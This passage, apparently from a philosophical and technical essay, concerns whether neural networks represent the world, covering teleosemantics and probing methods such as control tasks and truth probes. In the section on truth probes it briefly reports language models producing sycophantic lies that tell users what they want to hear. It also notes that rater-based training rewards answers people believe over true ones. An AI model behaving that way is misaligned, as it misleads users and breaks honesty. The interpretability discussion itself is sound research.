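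The same choice arises for artificial networks. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by the texture of their fur and labels a fur coat "dog". On an approach like Millikan's, the relevant state would be a false representation of a dog, because the presence of dogs made the later layers' answers correct during training. On an approach like Neander's, it would be a true representation of furry texture, followed by a poor inference. Teleosemantics allows for error in both cases, but where the error lies depends on which approach is used.

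### Swampman and the functions of learners

Theories that base representation on a system's history have trouble with systems that have no history. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that an accident in a swamp produces an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends can't tell the two apart. But Swampman has no ancestors, so on standard versions of teleosemantics, none of his brain states has a function or is about anything.

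Many people find this absurd. Millikan and Neander reply that intuition is a poor guide to the underlying nature of things. People in 1700 could naturally suppose that there could be water that was not H₂O, even though this was impossible. Other philosophers define functions by what would help an organism now, rather than by its history. Landau and Keren point out that language models did not evolve either, so a theory that ties content to evolution alone will be hard to apply to them.

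Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, still relies on history but requires much less of it. He calls an outcome a task function of a system if it meets two conditions. First, the system must produce the outcome robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Second, either a designer must have intended the system to produce it, or some process must have stabilised it. Evolution, learning from feedback, and the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival can each do this.

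He illustrates this with a simple machine that moves along a line. An internal register r tracks its distance from the starting point, and a fixed value t corresponds to the location of a power source. The machine computes δ = t − r and drives in the direction that brings δ to zero. If the power source is at 10 and the machine is at 4, δ is 6 and the machine moves forward until it arrives. If noise makes r too high by 3, the machine stops at 7, where r is 10. It fails to reach the power source, and we can explain this by saying that r misrepresented its position.

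Suppose an earthquake throws the same machine together from spare parts. At first, nothing makes stopping at 10 a success and stopping at 7 a failure. But once the machine has recharged at 10 a few times, its visits there help explain why it is still running, so if a fault then sends it to 7, that is a failure. So on Shea's view, Swampman has no representations when he appears, but starts to acquire them as soon as he learns from what he does.

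Shea argues against defining functions by future benefits instead, for two reasons. Almost any outcome would help a system in some circumstances, so this definition would give a system far too many functions. A benefit that has not happened yet also cannot explain why the system behaves as it does now.

### Which function does training supply?

Training a network resembles learning from feedback. The network produces an output, a formula called a loss function scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that later outputs score better. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured toads whose internal states helped them catch flies, and the function of a configuration of weights similarly depends on how it helps to minimise the loss.

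Any content a network has doesn't seem to be borrowed from engineers' intentions just because they choose the loss function. Shea does set aside functions that come from design when he explains where content originally comes from, but his account of learning doesn't restrict where the feedback comes from. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres acquires a new task function, even though the stimulation does nothing for its survival. A network that learns to reduce a loss seems to be in much the same position.

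So training plausibly supplies a function, but it is less clear which one, because most language models go through several kinds of training. Before the BERT model in Harding's example was trained on grammaticality, it had learned to guess hidden words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. GPT-3 could also perform new tasks from instructions or examples in its prompt, without changing its weights, and Harding thinks it is unclear whether this kind of adaptation determines functions at all.

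Whether a state is in error can depend on which function it is taken to have. Harding imagines that GPT-3 reads "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and names the patient as the unwell person, but names the doctor when "she" becomes "he". A natural hypothesis is that GPT-3 is in a state that represents the doctor as male. If the writers of its training text mostly had male doctors in mind, this state would help to predict that text, which is the function that pretraining gave it. In a system for working out who a pronoun refers to, the same state would lead to mistakes.

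Shea's theory can accept this, because he expects functions to conflict. Mating can be the function of a male spider's behaviour even when it gets him eaten, while other processes in him have the function of keeping him alive. Realists must then accept some loss of determinacy. A claim that GPT-3 misrepresents the doctor is incomplete until we say which function sets the standard, though each candidate function is a fact about the model's history, not about our interests.

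These functions also may not extend beyond text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's view that a model's states can be about the world only if the model has a function that involves the world. Such a function is hard to find in pretraining, where the only goal is to predict words. Later training might provide one, because it pushes the model to make its outputs match how things are.

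Whether later training gives a model a world-involving function depends on the details of that training. If human raters reward answers they believe, the model learns to produce answers that raters believe, which are not always true. A model rewarded when its code passes a test more plausibly has a world-involving function, because the result depends on what a computer does with the code.

### Good predictions of false sentences

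One of the two speakers in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that a model that has just finished pretraining misrepresents nothing "by its own lights" when it predicts a falsehood. For example, many people wrongly believe that we use only ten per cent of our brains, so a model given the words "Most people use only ten per cent of their" should predict "brains". This is an excellent prediction even though the sentence is false. In this speaker's view, a language model is wrong only in the borrowed sense that Wikipedia is wrong when it contains a falsehood that misleads its readers.

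*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a language model's internal states are not beliefs, because a belief is flawed if it is false. The model's task is to model its training data, so its internal states are correct to the extent that they help with that. A false but simple picture of the world might even let it learn the data more efficiently than a true one.

But this conclusion is compatible with misrepresentation, since the paper grants that the states could be false representations and denies only that their falsity is a defect. Animals may well have states of this kind. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a state that represents a predator as nearby can do its job even though it is false most of the times it occurs, because running away for no reason harms the animal much less than failing to run when a predator is there.

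A better argument for the objection, in Millikan's spirit, starts from what an internal state had to correspond to in order to help with prediction. If the state corresponds to what people write about brains, that explains the model's success with both true sentences and myths, whereas correspondence to how brains work would explain only its success with true sentences. So wherever the training text is reliably wrong, pretraining favours the reading on which the state is about what people write, and on that reading the state is accurate.

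This argument has no force where predicting the text depends on getting the subject matter right. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* mentions models that learn to continue the record of a board game and represent the position on the board to do so. In a record of legal play, the next move depends on the real position. A state that represents a piece as being on the wrong square will tend to cause bad predictions, so it is an error by the standard of prediction itself. Similarly, a model that processes "waltzes" as a verb where it is a noun is wrong about the text and will tend to predict the next words badly. Harding notes that the properties in her examples are all linguistic, so they avoid most of the worry about the wider world.

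A reader's comment on the dialogue proposes defining error by prediction, without reference to history. Suppose a "horse" state becomes active when an observer sees a cow at night. If the observer then thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely to appear when someone switches on a light, the state may mean "horse or cow at night". If the observer confidently expects a horse and sees a cow, the state was wrong. This test is useful for networks because we can compare their predictions with what comes next. But the test requires that the predictions already have content, and a language model's predictions have content only in a limited sense, as forecasts of the next piece of text.

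The objection therefore holds in fewer cases than it seems to. A purely pretrained model can misrepresent the grammar of a sentence or the position in a game, even if it has no false representation of how people use their brains.

### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues sort research on representation into three levels instead of choosing between these requirements. At Level 1, a state only has to carry information. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. At Level 3, the state must affect later processing or behaviour. They do not rank the levels, and a state that counts as a representation at a higher level need not count as one at a lower level.

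The usual test for a usable format is whether a linear decoder can extract the information. By this test, the retina does not represent which object a person is looking at. Its signals contain that information, since the rest of the brain extracts it from them, but this takes a great deal of further processing. The retina therefore meets Level 1 but not Level 2. Someone who takes the brain's more powerful decoder as the standard could say that the retina does represent objects. Claims at Level 2 always depend on assumptions about which decoder to use as the standard.

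The sameness network, with the idle unit k₅ added, has states that differ in which of these requirements they meet. The relevant information is whether the two faces have the same expression.

| Internal state | Carries the information | A linear decoder can extract it | Affects the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs x₃ and x₄ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unit k₄ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Idle unit k₅ | Yes | Yes | No |

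No weighted sum of x₃ and x₄ can separate matching faces from differing ones, because the matching cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the differing ones are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The hidden layers turn this distinction into a single number, 0 or 1. These layers are worth having because they add usable information, though they add no information in the sense of Level 1.

Real systems produce similar mismatches. Baker and colleagues cite work on an image network that had learned only to name an object's category. A linear decoder could recover the object's pose from the middle layers, but not from the input or the output, so the pose was in a usable format even though the task did not require it. Their example of a state that fails at Level 3 comes from experiments in which a person or monkey judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots. Many cells may carry information about the direction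 of some of the dots that could be useful for this judgement, but perhaps only some of those cells influence it.

Each level also treats error differently. At Level 1, there is no error. At Level 2, a researcher can call a state a misrepresentation relative to an assumed goal or decoder. If the job of the brain's face area is to find other people, its response to an electrical outlet that looks like a face is a mistake. At Level 3, a misrepresentation is a state that causes a particular failure by having an effect that would have been appropriate in other circumstances, as when a hand closes on empty air as though an object were there.

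At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when thinking about representations and which they used in their publications. Some thought at Level 3 but published at Level 2, or thought at Level 2 but published at Level 1. Nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that the word "representation" often implies more in a paper than the experiments were designed to show.

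Realists who hold that representations guide a network's outputs need evidence at Level 3, but even that evidence does not settle what a state represents. Biologists have known for decades that the optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, controls its strike at prey, but they still debate whether activity there represents something closer to "frog food" or to "small moving object".

The same difficulty arises on a small scale in the sameness network. Unit k₄ is 1 exactly when the expressions differ, and it affects the answer. Forcing it from 0 to 1 on the input (1, 0, 1, 1) changes the correct "no" to "yes", as it should if k₄ stood for a difference between the faces. But on the input (1, 1, 1, 1), where both pairs match, forcing k₄ to 1 leaves the answer at "yes", although matching shapes and differing faces should give "no". Forcing h₃ to 1 gives the appropriate answer in both cases.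 Unit k₄ and the pair h₃ and h₄ carry the same bit and both affect the output, but only the pair consistently affects it as a representation of the faces would.

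## Experiments that read information out of a network

Much of the published evidence that networks represent grammar, geography or truth comes from probes, which Harding treats as stand-ins for a network's later layers. A probe may score well because the network computed the information, because the probe computed it itself, or because the information was already plain in the input. Researchers have developed several controls to tell these cases apart.

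### Training and scoring a probe

To probe a network for parts of speech, a researcher starts with sentences in which people have labelled every word. The researcher runs the sentences through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activation vector for each word at one layer. The researcher then splits the pairs of vectors and labels into a training set and a test set, and adjusts the probe's weights until it predicts the training labels well. The researcher scores the probe on the test set because it could memorise the training pairs.

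A linear probe multiplies the activation vector h by a table of weights W, adds constants b and turns the totals into a probability for each label:

softmax(Wh + b)

As Harding explains, training minimises the cross-entropy between the true labels and the probe's predictions. For a word with one correct label, the cross-entropy is −log₂ of the probability the probe gives to that label.

Properties that are numbers, such as latitude, call for a different formula. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used ridge regression, which chooses W to minimise

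‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A is an activation vector, each row of Y holds the true values, and the second term discourages large weights. The probe's score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

Most probes are linear because a more powerful probe can compute a property itself instead of finding it in the network. For example, a probe with its own hidden layer, trained on the raw inputs of the sameness network, could learn to compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Its perfect score for whether the shapes match would then be evidence only of what the probe can compute. More generally, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the activation vectors preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.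 Another reason to use linear probes is that units in the next layer also begin by weighing and adding activations, so they could easily use whatever a linear probe finds. However, a network might store a property in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a standard set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so every occurrence of "dog" might be labelled an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can only learn them by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

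| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one, but it could also learn random labels almost as well as grammatical ones. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on in a sentence, a probe of the same design scored higher with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The slightly higher accuracy on the first layer may only mean that individual words are easier to identify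 there.

Researchers still use control tasks, and many current probes pass them easily. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested networks on small formal problems, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. On that problem, probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at the 50% baseline, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. A good control has to test for the shortcut that a probe might take, which isn't always word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's written reasoning would correct its answer if transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes still beat their controls,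 by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

High selectivity rules out memorising by the probe, but it doesn't show that the network processed the sentence. A linear probe would have high selectivity even on a fixed list of word vectors, before any processing, if nouns were near other nouns in that list.

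### Untrained networks

Another baseline is a network of the same design with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. In a similar experiment, the paper takes a copy of BERT with random weights and averages its activation vectors over each of 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe trained on these averages tells positive sentences from negative ones better than chance.

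A probe can detect sentiment in a network with random weights because those weights transform every sentence in the same way. A word like "dreadful" therefore leaves a similar pattern in the network's activations wherever it occurs, and the probe can learn which patterns go with bad reviews. The probe relies on information from the input that survives the transformation, so it can succeed even though the network hasn't computed sentiment.

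Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers then try to name what the inputs that activate an entry have in common, often using a language model to write and score the descriptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that these methods find apparently interpretable features even in randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It cites *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), by Heap and colleagues. So a sensible label for a feature is weak evidence that training produced the feature.

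When researchers compare a trained network with one with random weights, some apparent findings disappear and many others weaken. If a probe still does much better on the trained network, that shows training made a difference, but not what training changed or whether a much simpler method could have extracted the same property from the input.

### World models and commuting diagrams

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns the comparison with the input into a formal condition for when an internal state contains a "world model", a phrase researchers use loosely. Its opening example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the input is the camera image, and the model is the robot's situation on a simple floor plan. The robot's network contains this model if a simple function of its internal state correctly gives that situation.

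The table lists the parts of the definition, with examples from the sameness network and a network that predicts the text of product reviews.

| Symbol | Meaning | Sameness network | Review network |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | The world | Pairs of pictures | Reviewers and their feelings |
| α | How the world produces the input | Coding each picture as 0 or 1 | Writing and collecting reviews |
| X | The input | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | The text of a review |
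| f₁ | The earlier part of the network | The first hidden layer's sums | The earlier calculations |
| Z | The internal state | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | The activations of the units |
| g | A simple function of the internal state | h₁ + h₂ | The value of one chosen unit |
| M | The model | 0 if the shapes match, 1 if not | The writer's sentiment |
| φ₁ | A simple function of the world | Looking at the two shapes | A person's judgement of the sentiment |

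There are two routes from the world to the model. One goes through the input and the network, and the other goes straight from the world to the model. The internal state contains the model if both routes always arrive at the same place:

φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world

Mathematicians say that a diagram like this commutes. For a diamond and a circle, the network's route starts with the inputs (1, 0), which give h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, and then h₁ + h₂ = 1. A person looking at the shapes also answers 1, for "different". Trained networks rarely give an exact match, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation.

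Both g and φ₁ must come from classes of simple functions, such as linear ones, that the researcher fixes in advance. Otherwise, any function of the internal state would qualify, since we could define M as that function's output.

Even with the restriction, a network can pass merely because its input already contains the model. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function h of the input satisfies h(x) = g(f₁(x)). In the sameness network, such a function would be a weighted sum ax₁ + bx₂ + c that equals 0 when the shapes match and 1 when they differ. Its values at the matching inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), add up to a + b + 2c, and so do its values at the differing inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the first total would have to be 0 and the second 2, so no such function exists. Including x₃ and x₄ doesn't help, because they can stay the same in all four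 cases. Whether the shapes match is therefore a linear function of the hidden units but not of the inputs, so the network passes.

A further condition excludes models that can easily be recovered from the output. A network trained to classify sentiment has to contain something about sentiment, so finding it there is unsurprising. Li and colleagues call a model "emergent" if no simple function of the output recovers it. The sameness network also meets this condition. Its output is 0.01 whether only the shapes differ or only the faces differ, so you can't tell from the output whether the shapes match.

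The word "learned" is a little misleading, because the condition doesn't mention training. The sameness network would still meet the condition if someone wrote its weights by hand. A wide enough layer of random ReLU units would almost certainly meet it too, since a linear probe could read any property of the four binary inputs from that layer. Li and colleagues suggest comparing with a random function when the input and the internal state differ greatly in size, but the comparison seems worth making in every case.

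The condition excludes some results that look impressive. Suppose a physical system has n changing variables and a network receives a long series of measurements of only one quantity. Floris Takens's theorem implies that, under mild conditions, any 2n + 1 successive measurements already contain a smoothly distorted copy of the whole system's state. If researchers found that copy inside the network, the network could seem to have inferred the state when it might only have stored its recent inputs.

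### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained the review network in the table to predict the next character in Amazon reviews (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017). They found a single unit whose value tracked whether the review was positive or negative. Li and colleagues describe this unit as a state-of-the-art predictor of sentiment at the time, although nobody had trained the network to classify anything.

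The sentiment neuron easily meets the "learned" condition if the condition is taken literally. The function g reads the value of one unit, so an equally simple function of the input would read one coordinate of the text, such as whether the fortieth character is an "e", and no such function could detect sentiment. But this comparison is a weak test, because much of a review's sentiment is visible in its choice of words, which is presumably why the probe on the untrained BERT had some success. It is more impressive that the neuron did as well as systems designed to classify sentiment, since those systems had access to the same words.

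The unit also seems to be emergent, because the next character of a review usually gives little information about how the reviewer feels. Besides decoding sentiment from the unit, Radford and colleagues fixed its value, which changed the sentiment of the text the network generated. In a 2019 paper, Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest questioned how much the unit matters to the network's predictions, but Li and colleagues consider the paper's results unclear.

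### Maps of space and time

Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models. They ran 39,585 place names through each model, recorded the activation vector at the last piece of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They also trained probes to predict the locations of places in the United States and in New York City, and the dates of historical figures' deaths, works of entertainment and news headlines. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, R² was 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.86 for the United States and 0.84 for historical figures, but only 0.36 for New York City. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better.

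They also point out that a probe could produce a map that the model lacks. Suppose the model has only a direction in its activation space for each country, such as "in France" or "in Japan". A probe could learn each country's average latitude and longitude and place every town at the centre of its country. The map would look good, but its geometry would come from the probe's training labels.

To test whether the model has geometry of its own, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe, then used it to place that country's towns. They measured error as the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to a town's true location than the town's own predicted location was. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. In New York, leaving out a borough raised it from 0.26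 to 0.43, close to guessing. The probe tended to place a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the model has its own geometry, and they acknowledge that a hierarchy of regional features could also explain it. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119, though it's easier to fill a gap in a line than a gap in a map.

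Li and colleagues doubt that these maps count as learned. Texts about Marseille and Nice mention many of the same foods, people and weather, so simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map. It isn't obvious how to apply their condition to a language model, because its input is a series of codes for pieces of words, not a table of these counts. If each place name had its own input unit, a linear function could store every latitude as a weight, and no map of those places could count as learned. This lookup table would be useless for names outside the training set, so a fair comparison should use a function that is simple and also works on new names.

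*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested a rival of this kind on Gurnee and Tegmark's data. Static word embeddings give each word a fixed vector based on the words that occur near it, and Barenholtz represented each place by averaging the vectors of the words in its name. Linear probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2. Llama-2's advantage came mostly from putting places in the right country, and within a country every method ordered places poorly. Averaging also gives two places with the same name the same vector. When Barenholtz instead used static vectors for particular Wikipedia articles, they matched Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, on coordinates and the smallest Llama-2 on years of death. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an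 explanation for such similarities by tracing the geometry of both word embeddings and transformers to patterns in how words occur together.

These results weaken the claim that Llama-2 constructed a map by doing more than absorbing word associations, but they don't show that its internal states fail to represent location. Marseille and Nice appear alongside similar words partly because they are close together, so a state that tracks those words also tracks location. Whether the state represents the words or the location is the old problem of determinacy. Static embeddings also have no behaviour for their coordinates to guide, whereas a language model might use the same information to answer a question about travel. Comparing probe scores can't show whether it does.

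### How much the text gives away

The letters in a place's name can help predict its location, even without word associations. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) predicted coordinates from counts of the two- to four-letter sequences in each name and got an R² of 0.61 for places worldwide. The data may partly explain this result, since Gurnee and Tegmark report that about a quarter of their place names included a state or province, which they moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

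Garg calls such a score the floor and compares it with a ceiling, the best score that anyone could get from the full input. The useful figure is the share of the gap between them that the probe covers:

(probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

For places worldwide, the largest Llama-2 scores 0.91, which covers about 77% of the gap between 0.61 and a ceiling of 1 ((0.91 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61)). Garg applied the same method to other well-known probing results.

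| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, worldwide (R²) | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Coordinates, United States (R²) | 0.46 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Coordinates, New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Othello squares: black, white or empty (accuracy) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares: mine, theirs or empty (accuracy) | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| A user's age, gender, education and status (accuracy) | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

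The New York result could come entirely from borough names and street numbers. The conversations behind the last row were role-plays written to reveal the user's attributes, so they can't be used to test whether a model has inferred anything.

The Othello rows are for a network trained on records of games. In Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour, and Garg's floor is based on who placed each disc, ignoring flips. A linear probe for "black" and "white" does worse than this floor. But a linear probe gets 99% of the squares right when the labels are "mine" (discs of the player about to move) and "theirs" (the opponent's discs). The first probe did badly because it used the wrong labels, but its result alone would have suggested that the network didn't keep track of the flips in any easily usable form.

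Floors and ceilings also matter when a score changes. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate and probed them for the studies' total precision. When the data became noisier, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe covered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it. The noisier data contained less information about the total precision, and the internal states captured about as large a share of it as before.

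### Truth as the hard case

Researchers can look up where a place is, but it is harder to say what a probe should find when testing whether a language model believes a sentence. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give a reason to look inside the model. An economist can find out which of two claims a person thinks is likelier by offering a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is true. Nobody can pay a language model, but researchers can inspect every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to work out what to output.

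They set four standards for such a tag, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the tag is mostly right about matters the model has had a chance to learn. Coherence means that the tags fit together logically, so that a sentence and its negation are not both tagged as true. Uniformity means that the tag works the same way across subjects. Use means that the tag affects the model's output.

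Accuracy is the easiest standard for a probe to meet, even when it picks up patterns in the wording instead of the model's beliefs. Garg found that counts of letter and word sequences could identify true statements with 97% to 99% accuracy in two popular datasets that compare the sizes of numbers. Researchers also train truth probes on sentences labeled by whether they are in fact true, but a model's beliefs can be mistaken. If a model has a false belief about a city, a perfect belief probe should report that belief, and the usual scoring would count this as an error.

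One test of a truth probe's coherence is whether it still works on negated sentences. An earlier paper by Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative sentences failed this test. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements scored almost perfectly on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means that they ranked nearly every false sentence above every true one.

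A probe needs as much information to score 0 as to score 1, so these layers contain something relevant. A natural explanation is that the probe detects whether the things in a sentence belong together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both pair things that belong together, but only the first is true. If a probe is trained only on affirmative sentences, the disjunction problem arises, because the true sentences are also the ones that pair things that belong together, and the probe's score doesn't show which property it has found.

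In the middle layers, however, the same study's probes carried over well to negated sentences. Garg reports that published probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements about cities were 96% to 99% accurate on negated statements about translation, while a classifier using only the wording was at chance. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that negating statements did not affect how well its probes separated true from false, although it made the model's own stated judgements worse. Negation was an exception to the pattern it found across other ways of rewriting the statements, and its title attributes truthfulness representations to "superficial resemblance". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, but it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a very low bar for something supposed to resemble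 belief. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection therefore holds for some layers and training sets, but good probes now handle simple negation.

It remains unclear whether networks represent truth in the same way across tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on one task at a time and found that their directions were at right angles to one another, so a probe for one task was of little use on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found more mixed results in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, did not work on those five types, and probes trained on another kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one.

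That last result is weaker evidence for a general truth direction than it appears. If a model had a separate tag for each subject, at right angles to the others, a probe could add the directions together and score well on every subject, just as a probe could build a map out of separate country features. A better test is to train the probe without one kind of statement and then try it on that kind, and the sycophancy results show that probes fail this test for at least some kinds. The paper also found that sycophantic lies were further from other falsehoods in chat models than in the base models they came from, so the extra training that makes a model conversational may make a uniform tag harder to find.

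### From decoding to representation

A probe cannot show that a network uses the information, which is the fourth standard. A probe would score perfectly even on the sameness network's idle unit k₅. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the general mistake as citing the fact that a property can be read linearly from a network as evidence that the network computes it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends using probes to establish that information is present, compare layers and choose what to test with interventions. It advises against using probes alone to claim that a model depends on a property, or taking a low score as proof that the property is absent.

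A probe's success alone shows that a state carries information, which is Level 1 of the three levels that Baker and colleagues distinguish. If a linear probe does much better than its controls, an untrained network, and a simple function of the input, it shows that training has put the information into a convenient format, which is strong evidence at Level 2. The Othello probe for "mine" and "theirs" is close to this standard, but the probe for New York City is not.

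Probes also can't identify misrepresentation by themselves. If a part-of-speech probe labels the noun "waltzes" a verb, BERT's activation vector may misrepresent the word, or the vector may be correct and the probe wrong. A researcher can tell which only by finding out what BERT's later layers do with the vector.

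## Comparisons between a network's internal geometry and the world

A probe reads one activation vector at a time, but some researchers compare the relations among many vectors with the relations among things in the world. If the vectors for neighbouring cities are close together and those for distant cities are far apart, the arrangement resembles a map. A map represents a place by sharing its structure, and many philosophers think some brain states represent things in the same way. This idea appeals to realists about language models because a model that has received only text might still have an internal structure that matches the world.

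### Structural correspondence

A structural correspondence is a mapping under which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in a target domain. Let f pair each internal state with a thing, let R be a relation among the states, and let S be a relation among the things. The mapping is a structural correspondence if, for any two states a and b:

R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b))

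Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when the input names Lisbon, 0.2 for Madrid and 0.5 for Rome. If R is "is less than" and S is "is west of", the correspondence is perfect, because Lisbon is west of Madrid and Madrid is west of Rome. The spacing of the activations also roughly matches the cities' longitudes. The gap between 0.2 and 0.5 is three times the gap between 0.1 and 0.2, and Rome is about three times as far from Madrid in longitude as Madrid is from Lisbon. R and S can be different relations, as they are here, where R relates numbers and S relates cities.

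However, such correspondences are very easy to find. Activations that match the geographic order of Lisbon, Madrid and Rome match the alphabetical order of their names equally well. They also match the order of any three siblings' ages, if we pair the lowest number with the youngest child.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general version of this problem in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell. If any relation may count as R, then any collection with enough members has any structure we like. Suppose the activations were in the wrong order, with 0.5 for Lisbon, 0.1 for Madrid and 0.2 for Rome. We could define R as the relation that holds only from 0.5 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.5 to 0.2. This relation mirrors "is west of" because we defined it to do so. We can exclude such relations by allowing only natural ones, such as order or distance, but activations that match the cities'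 order from west to east would still match their alphabetical order too.

### Exploiting a correspondence

According to Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, philosophers who base representation on structure broadly agree that a system must not only correspond in structure to what it represents but also exploit that correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task.

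One example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region that contains place cells. Each place cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for adjacent locations excite each other strongly and tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. Several models of route planning propose that the rat's brain uses these connections "offline" to find the shortest way to a goal. If the models are right, the rat reaches the goal because the connections match the layout. A strong connection between cells for two places separated by a wall would be an error and would send the rat the wrong way.

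Williams, drawing on Shea, distinguishes two requirements for relations among internal states to represent relations in the world. The first, causal sensitivity, is that later processing must respond to the internal relation. Slight differences in neurons' colour might happen to mirror something in the world, but they fail this requirement because nothing in the brain responds to them. The second, success relevance, is that the system's success must depend on how well the internal relation matches the external one. Distances between states in a frog's brain could match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain were sensitive to those internal distances, the match would fail this requirement because the asteroids have nothing to do with the frog's success at catching flies.

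### Colour words and colour space

The best-known search for real-world structure inside text-only models is *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021). They chose colour because researchers already have a good map of it, the CIELAB colour space. CIELAB gives each colour three coordinates, for lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow, and the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people.

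Abdou and colleagues used a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. They kept the 18 most common terms and placed each term at the average CIELAB position of the samples people gave that name. They then put each term into 366 matched sentences of the form "the skirt is red", ran the sentences through three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA), and averaged the activation vectors.

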